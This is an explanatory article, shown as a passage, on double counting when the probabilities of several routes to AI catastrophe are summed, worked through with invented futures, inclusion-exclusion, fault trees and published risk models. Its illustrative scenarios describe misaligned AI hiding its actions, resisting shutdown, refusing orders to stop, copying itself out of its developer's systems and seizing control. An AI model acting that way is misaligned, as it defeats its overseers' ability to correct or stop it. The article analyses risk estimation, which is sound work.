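# Double counting when the probabilities of different routes to AI catastrophe are added

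## What is being added, and how one catastrophe gets counted twice

Double counting, in estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI), is the error of adding the probabilities of several kinds of AI catastrophe as though no catastrophe could be of two kinds at once. Researchers, forecasters and commentators often estimate the probability that advanced AI will lead to disaster for humanity, nicknamed "p(doom)". Many of them first estimate the chances that AI systems escape human control and do terrible harm, that people deliberately use AI to do such harm, and that AI sets off a great war. Then they add these chances together. But if a terrorist uses an AI system that nobody can control as a weapon, the disaster is both a loss of control and a deliberate misuse, so the sum includes its probability twice.

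How much double counting matters depends on how common catastrophes that involve more than one route are, and on what the separate probabilities measure, which is less obvious than it seems.

### The usual routes

A route is a kind of causal path by which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Four of them come up again and again.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The worry is that a capable enough system would hide what it was doing, resist attempts to shut it down, and end up beyond anyone's control.

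In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. This can happen even when the system works exactly as its makers designed it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute the danger to the loss of bottlenecks, because one motivated person with AI help might do what used to take a team of experts.

AI could also cause a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. If governments believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will give its first owner a decisive advantage, a country falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival develops AGI.

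The last route is a gradual loss of human control, without a malicious actor or a single disastrous event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms and governments handing work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Economies and states serve people tolerably well today partly because they need people to run. Once they no longer do, that pressure disappears, and people may find they can no longer change course.

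This list is common but not official. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes two overviews of the field that have no heading for war. One divides the field into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and the other into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

Anyone deciding where to spend money or effort needs separate estimates for the routes, mainly because they call for different remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent, since vetting users does little about a hostile system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. A remedy for one route can even make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum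 and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

A list of risks that is good for choosing remedies may be unsuitable for adding probabilities. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to be combinations.

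The word "independent" can mislead here, because independent risks can still both happen. *Against racing to AGI* calls its catastrophic risks independent and argues on that basis that solving alignment would leave the other risks in place. In probability theory, two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the chance of the other. Neither sense makes the events mutually exclusive. Two coin tosses, for example, are independent, and both can come up heads.

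### One outcome at a time

Before anyone adds two route estimates, both have to be estimates of the same event. In this field they often are not.

Human extinction, the narrowest of the usual outcomes, means that no humans remain alive. Existential catastrophe is broader. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines it to include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. The definition is not settled, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on lost value with others based on lost potential. Many authors also use "catastrophe" alone for something milder. Grey and Segerie apply it to harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery.

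AI takeover is a different sort of event because it concerns who is in charge, not how people fare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) counts takeover by a well-aligned AI that accepts correction as a good outcome, and the only one that brings extreme abundance. Conversely, a man-made plague could kill everyone without an AI takeover.

Suppose someone adds a 10% chance of AI takeover, a 6% chance of extinction through misuse and a 4% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The total is 20%, but it isn't the probability of any one kind of outcome, because the three figures measure different kinds. Adding mismatched outcomes can also cause double counting, regardless of what causes them. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so adding the chance of extinction to the chance of existential catastrophe counts every extinction twice.

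Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, and that estimates using different definitions or time horizons cannot simply be combined. For example, a 5% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance "ever" are probabilities of different events. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents an online tool that addresses this by labelling the whole calculation with the danger in question and the number of years.

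### A danger is not yet a catastrophe

People also confuse the chance that a danger exists with the chance that it ends in disaster. The word "risk" adds to the confusion. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) finds at least four meanings in use, one of which is the unwanted event itself. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

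Misalignment shows why the difference matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a severe loss of control could occur only if an AI system had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. A misaligned system that is too weak, or that has no access to anything important, is a danger that does not lead to catastrophe.

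Herrington's tool therefore takes two numbers for each branch, the chance of being in a certain kind of world and the chance that the catastrophe happens in a world of that kind. Multiplying them gives the chance of both together. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 possible futures somebody builds a powerful misaligned system, and that in 100 of those 500 a catastrophe follows in which the misalignment plays a part. The chance that such a system is built is 50%, and the chance that such a catastrophe follows if it is built is 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%. This is the route probability, the chance that a catastrophe happens and that the route plays a part in it, and it is the only one of the three figures that belongs in a sum of routes.

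The phrase "plays a part" excludes catastrophes that the misaligned system did not help cause. Suppose another 10 of those 500 futures end in a nuclear war that would have gone the same way if the misaligned system had never existed. Someone who asks only how often catastrophe occurs in worlds with a misaligned system will find 110 cases and arrive at 11%. That estimate includes the 10 wars only because a misaligned system happened to exist at the time, and they will be counted again in the estimate for war.

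### Three kinds of overlap

Overlap is the set of futures that belong to two or more routes. A future can enter that set in three different ways.

Some catastrophes would need both misuse and misalignment. For example, a terrorist group that wants to cripple a country might give an AI agent money, a sweeping goal and no supervision. If the agent is misaligned, it might take over power stations and communications as ordered, then carry on abroad and block the group's attempts to stop it. Without the terrorists, nobody would have released such a system, and an obedient system would have stopped when told to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes the start of such a scenario, in which a malicious person creates ideal conditions for a power-seeking AI system by giving it ambitious goals and little oversight. Someone estimating the probability of catastrophe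 from misuse is right to include this scenario, and so is someone estimating the probability from misalignment, but adding their figures counts it twice.

War and gradual loss of control can also combine to cause a catastrophe, which is called joint causation. For example, two rival armed forces might hand more and more of their early warning and targeting to AI systems over twenty years. Each step makes sense because the systems are faster and usually right, but the officers who could once overrule them lose the practice and then the authority. A false alarm then starts an exchange of missiles that nobody can stop. This catastrophe required both the hostility between the two countries and the gradual loss of human command.

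A cause may also contribute indirectly. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* distinguishes a war that wipes out humanity directly from one that ruins trust and cooperation, leaving the world less able to deal with some other threat. If a misaligned system later causes a catastrophe because governments no longer talk to each other, the war arguably contributed to it. How much a cause must contribute before it counts is a matter of convention, and two estimators with different conventions will disagree about the overlap even if they agree about everything that happens.

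A catastrophe is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a cult uses an obedient AI model to design a pathogen and releases it in several airports. In the same week, a misaligned system with no connection to the cult releases a different pathogen through a laboratory it controls. Both diseases spread, and either would have been enough to bring civilization down, so removing only one would not have prevented the catastrophe. This future still counts toward the probability of both routes, so adding those probabilities counts it twice.

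Timing affects which route a catastrophe should be counted under. If the cult's pathogen kills everyone in March, and the misaligned system would not have acted until September, then misalignment was a danger in that future but played no part in the catastrophe, so the future should be counted only under misuse. Yet someone who considers misalignment in isolation may well count it too, by asking whether the system would have succeeded if nothing else had caused a catastrophe first.

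Two AI catastrophes could happen in the same future. For example, terrorists could use AI to help start a pandemic in the 2040s that kills a fifth of humanity, and after the survivors rebuild, a misaligned system could take permanent control of the economy in the 2070s. Someone estimating the chance that *any* AI catastrophe happens this century should count that future once, even though it contains two disasters with different causes.

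This can happen only if people survive the first disaster, so whether such cases exist depends on how the outcome is defined. There are none if the outcome is extinction, but a broader definition allows many. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilization could recover from a collapse and still be subject to permanent disempowerment. The two disasters may also be related. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes the view that AI could slowly erode political and economic systems until they are less resilient and more likely to collapse. A pandemic might do similar damage, in which case the terrorists' attack would have made it easier for the misaligned system to cause the second disaster thirty years later, in the 2070s.

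### A thousand futures

This invented example has 1,000 equally likely futures, each a complete history of the world up to 2100. Catastrophe is defined broadly, as either a disaster involving AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity or people permanently losing control over their future. For simplicity, the example has only three routes to catastrophe and leaves out gradual loss of control.

| Routes that play a part in the catastrophe | Futures out of 1,000 |
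|---|---|
| Misalignment | 100 |
| Misuse | 60 |
| War | 40 |
| Misalignment and misuse | 30 |
| Misalignment and war | 10 |
| Misuse and war | 10 |
| Misalignment, misuse and war | 5 |

Each row includes every future that involves the named routes, even if it also involves others. The 100 misalignment futures therefore include the 30 that also involve misuse, and those 30 include the 5 that involve all three routes.

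Three specialists who each looked at one route would correctly report 10%, 6% and 4%. These add up to 20%, or 200 of the 1,000 futures. But the future with the terrorists and their uncontrollable agent is among both the 100 and the 60, so it is counted twice. Each of the 5 futures that involve all three routes is counted three times. So a catastrophe happens in fewer than 200 futures.

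## The arithmetic of overlapping probabilities

### Adding, subtracting and adding back

Start with misalignment and misuse, and leave war aside for a moment. Misalignment plays a part in 100 of the 1,000 futures and misuse in 60, which makes 160. Subtracting 30 for the futures on both lists, so that each counts once, leaves 130 futures with a catastrophe by at least one of the two routes. As probabilities, that is 10% + 6% − 3% = 13%. For any two events A and B,

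P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where "or" covers the case in which both happen. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent. If they are mutually exclusive, the last term is zero and a plain sum is exactly right.

To bring in war, treat "misalignment or misuse" as one event with 130 futures and use the same rule again. War adds 40 futures, less those that were already among the 130. Ten of the war futures also involve misalignment and ten involve misuse, but five of them involve both, so the number to subtract is 10 + 10 − 5 = 15. The answer is 130 + 40 − 15 = 155 futures. Written out in full, the rule for three events is

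P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

and the example becomes 20% − 5% + 0.5% = 15.5%. The last term is there because of the 5 futures that involve all three routes. The plain sum includes each of them three times, and subtracting the three pairwise overlaps takes each of them out three times, so without the last step they would vanish from the total altogether.

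Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion, and it works for any number of events. It adds the probabilities of single events, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples, subtracts those of quadruples, and so on. A future that involves four routes appears 4 times among the single events, 6 times among the pairs, 4 times among the triples and once in the quadruple, so it is counted 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 time.

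The formula is hard to use because it needs a probability for every combination of one or more routes. Each route is either in a combination or out of it, so n routes have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, excluding the empty one. Three routes need the seven numbers in the table above, the four usual routes need 15, and a list of ten would need 1,023. People who publish route estimates usually give only the probability of each route on its own.

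### What fewer numbers can establish

The single figures alone still limit the total. It cannot be lower than the largest of them, because the total already includes the 10% chance of a catastrophe involving misalignment. It cannot be higher than their sum, by Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. So with figures of 10%, 6% and 4%, the total lies between 10% and 20%. It could be 10%, if every catastrophe from misuse or war also involved misalignment, or 20%, if no catastrophe involved more than one route.

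Knowing even one overlap narrows this range considerably. Suppose the estimator also estimates a 3% probability of a catastrophe involving both misalignment and misuse. The probability of a catastrophe involving at least one of the two is then exactly 13%. War can add between 0 and 4 percentage points, so the total lies between 13% and 17%.

Knowing all three pairwise overlaps narrows the range to one percentage point, from 15% to 16%. Subtracting all of them from the sum gives 20% − 5% = 15%, a lower limit named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni. It is too low by the 5 futures that involve all three routes, because the sum counts each of them three times and the subtraction removes all three. The Hunter-Worsley bound gives an upper limit by subtracting only the overlaps of pairs that link all the routes together without forming a loop. With three routes, that means any two of the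 three pairs. Subtracting the overlap of misalignment and misuse (3%) and that of misalignment and war (1%) gives 16%. A future with all three routes is now counted once, because two of its three counts have been subtracted. The 5 futures that combine misuse and war without misalignment are still counted twice, which makes this limit higher than the true 15.5%.

An estimator with three routes could therefore get very close to the right total by also estimating how often each pair of routes would occur together. Doing this for only the two most probable routes is still worthwhile.

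### Assuming independence

The usual shortcut is to assume that the routes are independent and work out the chance that none of them leads to catastrophe. In the example the world avoids catastrophe from misalignment with probability 0.90, from misuse with probability 0.94 and from war with probability 0.96. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is the product of these numbers, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

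1 − 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 18.8%.

This is a better estimate than 20%, but it is still well above 15.5% and even above the upper limit of 16%. It is too high because the routes in the example are far from independent. If they were independent, misalignment and misuse would coincide in 10% of 6% of futures, or 6 out of 1,000, but in the table they coincide in 30. Half of the 60 futures with a misuse catastrophe also involve misalignment, compared with a tenth of all futures. Statisticians call events like these, where one makes the other more likely, positively associated.

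Positive association lowers the total when the estimate for each route stays fixed. If misuse makes misalignment more likely, that is bad news if it means someone's estimate for misalignment should go up, but here the estimates don't change. The three specialists' lists have 100, 60 and 40 entries, and the more often the same future appears on several lists, the fewer different futures those 200 entries describe.

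One would also expect routes that share a cause to be positively associated. Suppose governments and AI companies will turn out to be either careless or careful, with equal probability. If they are careless, misalignment and misuse each have a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of each other. If they are careful, neither ever does. Averaged over both cases, each route has a probability of 20%, so the plain sum is 40% and the independence formula gives 36%. The correct total is 32%, half of the 64% chance of catastrophe in the careless case. Neither route affects the other in this example, and they are associated only because nobody knows yet whether governments and companies will be careless or careful.

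Association can also be negative. A major war might destroy the chip factories and data centres that a dangerous AI system would have needed, which would make a misalignment catastrophe less likely in futures with such a war than in futures overall. The correct total is then higher than the independence formula gives, but still no higher than the sum of the separate probabilities.

With three or more routes, the formula can also fail even when every pair of routes is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first can land heads, the second can land heads, and the two can match. Each of these three events has a probability of 50%, and any two of them are independent. The formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% that at least one of them happens. But the right answer is 100%, because if neither coin lands heads, both land tails and therefore match.

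An estimator who doubts that the routes are independent can instead estimate the probability of each route given that the earlier ones did not lead to catastrophe, but this requires asking for conditional probabilities from the start.

### How large the error gets

If two routes to catastrophe are independent, the sum of their probabilities exceeds the chance that at least one occurs by the product of the two probabilities. That product is tiny when the probabilities are small, but it grows quickly as they rise.

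| Probability of each of two independent routes | Plain sum | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.99% |
| 30% | 60% | 51% |
| 60% | 120% | 84% |

If two independent routes each have a 1% probability, the error from adding them is negligible. At 30% each, the sum is 9 percentage points too high. At 60% each, the sum is 120%, which is obviously wrong. The error can also be large when many small probabilities are added. Ten independent routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 40%.

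Engineers can often ignore the product of the two probabilities because it is so small. In *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) calculate the probability that a sealing function fails in either of two ways, one with a probability of about one in a million and the other about three in a trillion. They subtract the product, as the rule requires, but it is only about three in a billion billion and doesn't visibly change the result. People who estimate AI catastrophe at 10% or 30% are working with probabilities whose product is too large to ignore.

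Adding probabilities can greatly overstate the total even when they are small, if the routes are not independent. If two routes each have a probability of 1% and always occur together, the sum is 2% but the correct total is 1%. For someone comparing AI with other dangers, or deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, the doubling matters more than the difference of one percentage point.

The sum of the route probabilities divided by the correct total equals the average number of listed routes involved in each catastrophe. In the example, there are 200 entries for 155 catastrophes, so the average is about 1.29 and the sum is about 29% too high. If every catastrophe involved exactly one route, the average would be 1 and the sum would be correct.

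This turns a question about probabilities into one about what catastrophes would look like. Grey and Segerie, as mentioned above, expect most real cases to be combinations. If this holds for the routes on a particular list, more than half of catastrophes involve at least two routes, so the average number of routes per catastrophe is above 1.5. Route probabilities that sum to 20% then imply a total probability of less than 13.4% for catastrophe by any of those routes. If instead one catastrophe in ten involved two routes and the rest involved only one, the average would be 1.1 and the total about 18%.

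### One cause in two branches

Analysts who want more detail than one number per route can break each route into steps. A common tool for this is the fault tree, a diagram with the bad outcome, called the top event, at the top. The analyst works down through the outcome's possible causes to basic events, which the diagram does not break down further. Causes are joined by AND gates, which require everything below them to happen, or OR gates, which require at least one thing below them to happen.

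A fault tree leads to double counting when one basic event appears in two branches and the analyst treats it as two events. Suppose there is a 20% chance that thieves copy a dangerous AI model. If they do, there is a 30% chance that someone uses the copy to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, and a 40% chance that the copy, running without its safeguards, escapes control and causes a separate catastrophe. Assume that, given the theft, these two outcomes are independent.

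The misuse branch has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and the misalignment branch 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Adding them gives 14%. An analyst who knows better than to add might use the OR rule for independent branches, 1 − 0.94 × 0.92, and get 13.5%. Both answers are too high. The branches are not independent, because both need the same theft. The right method is to count the theft once and ask how likely it is that at least one of the further steps follows:

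0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.2 × 0.58 = 11.6%.

In 1,000 futures, 200 have a theft. Of these, 60 have the pathogen, 80 have the escape and 24 have both, so 60 + 80 − 24 = 116 have a catastrophe. The OR rule puts the overlap at 6% of 8%, or about 5 futures, because it treats the two routes as if each needed a separate theft. Both routes depend on the same theft, so the probability of the overlap is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%, or 24 futures. The OR rule therefore corrects only about a fifth of the double counting.

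Reliability engineers have long known about this problem. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes repeated basic events as the exception to the usual assumption that all basic events are independent, since "a basic event and its repetition are physically the same events". The paper also warns that treating many events that cannot occur together as independent can make the calculated probability of the top event too high.

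### Cut sets and simulation

One way to avoid double counting is to rewrite the tree as a list of minimal cut sets before assigning any probabilities. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The example has two, theft with pathogen and theft with escape, and listing them shows that the theft is in both.

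The list also leaves out redundant combinations. Suppose the theft alone were enough for a catastrophe, perhaps because it starts a war. Then "theft" would be a cut set by itself, and the two longer combinations would drop off the list because neither adds a new route to catastrophe. An analyst who added up the branches of the original tree would count the futures containing those combinations two or three times.

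Adding the probabilities of the cut sets still gives 14%. The analyst has to apply inclusion-exclusion to them, counting each basic event only once when calculating the probability that two cut sets occur together. Here that means subtracting 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4% from 14%, which gives 11.6%. As the number of cut sets grows, the number of combinations again increases very rapidly.

Computer programs often avoid double counting with a binary decision diagram, the method in *BDDs Strike Back* (2022). The program checks one basic event at a time, starting with the theft. Without a theft, there is no catastrophe in this tree. A theft followed by the pathogen attack ends in catastrophe, and this path has a probability of 6%. If there is a theft but no pathogen attack, the program checks whether the copy escaped. The path with a theft, no attack and an escape also ends in catastrophe, and its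 probability is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 5.6%. No future can follow both paths, so the program can add their probabilities to get 11.6%.

Simulation also avoids double counting. A computer generates a random future by determining first whether the theft happens, with a probability of 20%, and then whether each further step follows. It must determine whether the theft happens only once per future and use that result in both branches. It repeats this many times and counts the futures that end in catastrophe. A future with both a pathogen attack and an escape adds only one to the count, so nobody has to calculate the overlap. With 10,000 trials, the result would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of 11.6%. Very rare outcomes need far more trials, since something with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in 10,000 of them.

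Risk analysts also use "simulation" for a method that does not correct double counting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of running Monte Carlo simulations, which are calculations with many random draws, through fault trees to show how uncertain the result is. An analyst might say that the probability of a theft is between 10% and 30%. The computer tries many values in that range, but it puts each one into the same formula. If the formula adds the two branches, all the results will be too high, and so will the range of uncertainty around them.

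### Shared causes in models of AI risk

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe, in which a system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power destructively. Most of what the paper models belongs to the misalignment route. At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins six conditions that must all hold, including that somebody creates a self-improving AI, that containment fails and that human attempts to make its goals safe fail. Lower down, OR gates join alternatives, such as an AI of new design, a digital copy of a human brain and a residual "other" type.

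Some causes in Barrett and Baum's diagram affect several branches. For example, boards that review risky research could stop projects of each type and could also insist on containment. They draw each board as a decision with a separate arrow to each event it influences, so anyone turning the diagram into a computer program could treat the boards as a single shared factor.

Barrett and Baum are less explicit about repeated failures. The part of their tree about unsafe goals covers three approaches to the problem, five ways each could fail (such as a flawed theory or sabotage by an adversary) and two periods in which the failure could occur, which makes 30 boxes at the bottom. One philosophical mistake could plausibly ruin more than one of these approaches, and someone who put a probability in each box and treated the boxes as independent would miss that. Barrett and Baum did not make this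 mistake because they put in no probabilities. They considered many of the numbers too uncertain and left them for later work.

In a fault tree like Barrett and Baum's, the effect of a shared cause depends on the kind of gate above it. Take two events with a probability of 50% each. If they are independent, the chance of both (an AND gate) is 25% and the chance of at least one (an OR gate) is 75%. If they always occur together, both chances are 50%. So an analyst who wrongly treats such events as independent will underestimate the probability at an AND gate and overestimate it at an OR gate. Weak review boards, for example, could make it more likely both that somebody builds the AI and that nobody contains it. Catastrophe in the model requires both, so ignoring the connection would make the risk look smaller than it is. Double counting between routes is an error at an OR gate, but the estimates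 for the individual routes may contain errors in the opposite direction.

Barrett and Baum were unsure which gate to use for the measures that might make an AI's goals safe, so they labelled those gates "AND/OR?" and suggested trying both possibilities, perhaps with a probability for each. For two independent failures at 50% each, an AND gate gives 25% and an OR gate gives 75%, so the choice of gate can matter more than any overlap.

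The MTAIR project tried to map a much wider set of arguments. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and covers how advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might improve, whether safety research would help and how things could go wrong. The project's software treats repeated events properly by storing each hypothesis only once. When a hypothesis matters in several parts of the map, its other appearances are copies linked to the original, so a change to one changes them all.

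The map also combines misuse and misalignment before their probabilities would be added. In one of its main scenarios, a single project gains overwhelming power and causes a catastrophe either because its AI is misaligned or because the people in charge have terrible aims. Both causes fall under one condition, that the leading project is misaligned with humanity, so a future with both a misaligned AI and malicious owners counts only once. MTAIR's software could take probability estimates, and the project intended to collect them from experts and run simulations, but its report, too, describes the map's structure and does not estimate the total risk.

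More recent work includes numbers, though mostly for narrower risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a method they developed at the organisation SaferAI and tested on cyberattacks. They ask experts for the probability of each step in an attack and combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probabilities of others. Where an attacker has several independent ways to succeed, they use the OR rule. Where the ways share a step, they calculate that step directly instead of combining the branches' totals, which is the correction from 13.5% to 11.6% in the stolen-model example. They use a separate gate for options that exclude each other, such as smuggling data out through a hidden network channel or having an insider carry it out on a USB stick. Where one cause, such as the attacker's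 skill, affects several steps, they can give those steps a common parent in the diagram.

Murray and colleagues still leave out some connections. For example, they note that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but their model does not include this. Ignoring it makes the estimate of expected damage too low, because futures with many attackers would also tend to be ones where each attack is more likely to work.

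The cyber models measure harm in dollars of damage, which also makes overlap less of a problem. If two separate attacks happen in the same year, the damage from both counts, so an analyst can add the expected losses whether or not the attacks are independent. Extinction happens at most once, so the method for adding up cybercrime losses can't simply be carried over to the question of whether humanity survives.

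Touzet and colleagues, also largely from SaferAI, reject approaches that just add up individual failure probabilities. Besides Bayesian networks, they recommend copulas, functions that describe how strongly several quantities are associated without changing the probabilities of each one. Someone with separate figures of 10%, 6% and 4% for the routes could use a copula to see how the total falls as the association between them gets stronger, but would need to estimate the strength of that association some other way.

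The field lacks that information. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts and their own analysis of the state of the art to report that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But accounting for such connections takes a lot of work. Going from five parameters to ten in a risk model raises the number of pairs to consider from 10 to 45, and in a Bayesian network the tables of probabilities can grow exponentially. Jackson and colleagues add that modelling the connections may require new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

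They also point out that risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of them may in effect give a lower limit on the risk. A model could count some futures twice and omit others, so its total might be too high or too low. Correcting only the overlap would then lower the figure without necessarily making it more accurate.

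## Dividing outcomes into cases that cannot both happen

Inclusion-exclusion corrects double counting by subtracting the overlaps between cases. Someone estimating the risk can instead start with cases that do not overlap. A partition divides all possible outcomes into cases, called cells, so that each outcome falls into exactly one cell. The probability that the outcome falls into any of several cells is then the sum of those cells' probabilities.

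Every possible future must fall into exactly one case, so that none is counted twice or left out. The probabilities of all the cases, including the one without a catastrophe, then add up to 100%.

Exclusive category names do not prevent double counting if the figures entered under them cover overlapping outcomes. Suppose an analyst has one category for misalignment and another for misuse without misalignment, and enters the 10% and 6% given by the specialists from the example. The misuse specialist's 6% covers misuse with or without misalignment, so the 30 futures that involve both routes are still counted twice.

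### Four ways to divide the same futures

The most thorough method gives every combination of routes its own cell. For the thousand invented futures, the cells look like this:

| Routes that play a part, and no others | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | 65 |
| Misuse | 25 |
| War | 25 |
| Misalignment and misuse | 25 |
| Misalignment and war | 5 |
| Misuse and war | 5 |
| Misalignment, misuse and war | 5 |
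| No catastrophe | 845 |

The seven catastrophe cells add up to 155, the same total that inclusion-exclusion gave. The 100 misalignment futures are now spread over four cells (65, 25, 5 and 5), which can be added to recover the old figure, so this method loses no information.

This method needs as many estimates as inclusion-exclusion does, and many of the cases are hard to think about. Few people, for example, have a considered opinion on how likely a catastrophe involving war and misuse but not misalignment is. The method also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each route was involved, which is awkward when a war contributed only by ruining trust between governments thirty years earlier.

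A tree of yes-or-no questions can be shorter. The first question might be whether the AI system did what its operators wanted. If it did, the next might be whether they wanted to do great harm. This gives three cases: the system disobeyed its operators, it obeyed operators who wanted to do great harm, or it obeyed operators who did not. Each question has only one answer for each future, so no future can fall into two cases. The questions don't have to be about routes, so the person drawing the tree can choose the features that are easiest to estimate.

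The terrorists' AI agent attacked power stations as ordered and then ignored instructions to stop. Because it disobeyed, the case goes in the first cell, which does not record what the terrorists wanted. Asking the second question on both branches of the tree would keep that information, but it would require a fourth cell.

Trees don't separate outcomes reliably when a question has no clear answer. In the story of the two armed forces that gradually lost command of their systems, it isn't clear whether the systems were still doing what their operators wanted when the missiles were launched. A single estimator can choose one answer and apply it consistently. But if one specialist estimates the probability of catastrophe from disobedient systems, another estimates it for obedient ones, and they interpret the question differently, both may count the same war, or neither may.

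With a priority rule, the estimator ranks the routes and counts each mixed catastrophe under the highest-ranked route that played a part in it. This takes only one estimate per route. The total is the same whatever the ranking, but the figures for the separate routes are not:

| Ranking | Misalignment | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, war | 100 | 30 | 25 | 155 |
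| Misuse, war, misalignment | 65 | 60 | 30 | 155 |
| War, misalignment, misuse | 90 | 25 | 40 | 155 |

Misuse gets 60 futures in one row and 25 in another, although both rows cover the same futures. A reader who sees only "misuse: 2.5%" could easily conclude that misuse is a minor problem. For someone deciding how much to spend on vetting users, the relevant number is 60, because vetting might also have stopped the terrorists from getting their agent. Splitting each mixed case into shares would be less lopsided, but someone would have to decide the shares.

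The last method is to count each future under whichever catastrophe comes first. The future with a terrorist pandemic in the 2040s and an AI takeover in the 2070s counts only under misuse. This method suits people who picture the future as a series of dangers to survive, and it works well when a future contains two separate disasters. It doesn't help when two routes combine in one disaster. In the example of the terrorists' agent, misuse and misalignment together caused a single catastrophe, so neither came first, and the estimator needs another rule to classify it.

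Slow catastrophes are harder to assign to a case, because it is unclear when they happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Suppose AI-driven fraud and propaganda weaken banks and courts for twenty years, and a moderate cyberattack destroys them in 2060. The catastrophe could date from the attack, or from the unknown year when recovery became impossible. If a catastrophic war breaks out in 2057, the choice of date may determine which catastrophe came first.

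### What "other" can and cannot do

Most lists of routes leave something out, so a careful estimator adds a residual category. Ord, for example, put the risk from unforeseen anthropogenic causes at 1 in 30. Deogin (2022) cites this figure in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* as a sign that even Ord accepts how unpredictable the future is.

Adding a residual category makes a list complete by definition, but it doesn't help anyone estimate that category's probability. Ord's 1 in 30 is a guess about risks nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to see what evidence would support 1 in 30 over 1 in 100.

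A residual category also doesn't remove overlap between the named routes. If the figures for misuse and misalignment both include the terrorists' agent, that case is still counted twice after a line for "other" is added. The residual can also create a new overlap. If "other" means any catastrophe in which an unlisted cause played a part, it will include some that also involved misuse. To be exclusive, it has to mean catastrophes in which none of the named routes played a part.

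A residual can, however, expose double counting. Suppose someone believes, on separate grounds, that the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route is 18%. Subtracting the 15.5% for the three named routes leaves 2.5% for everything else. Subtracting the plain sum of 20% instead leaves minus 2%, which is impossible for a probability, so either the overall estimate is too low or the sum for the named routes is too high.

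### A model that counts mixed cases as loss of control

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about AI. One of its two questions was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). One essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), puts this at about 6%, and the chance of AGI causing an existential catastrophe in any other way at about another 6%. It concludes that Open Philanthropy should consider spending more on these other risks, particularly nuclear war and engineered pandemics made worse by AI.

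They wanted a list of catastrophes that was both mutually exclusive and complete, and they began with a total probability to divide among them. The forecasting site Metaculus showed a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if such a catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17%. To get the probability given AGI by 2070, they divided by 65%, a figure from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and got 26%.

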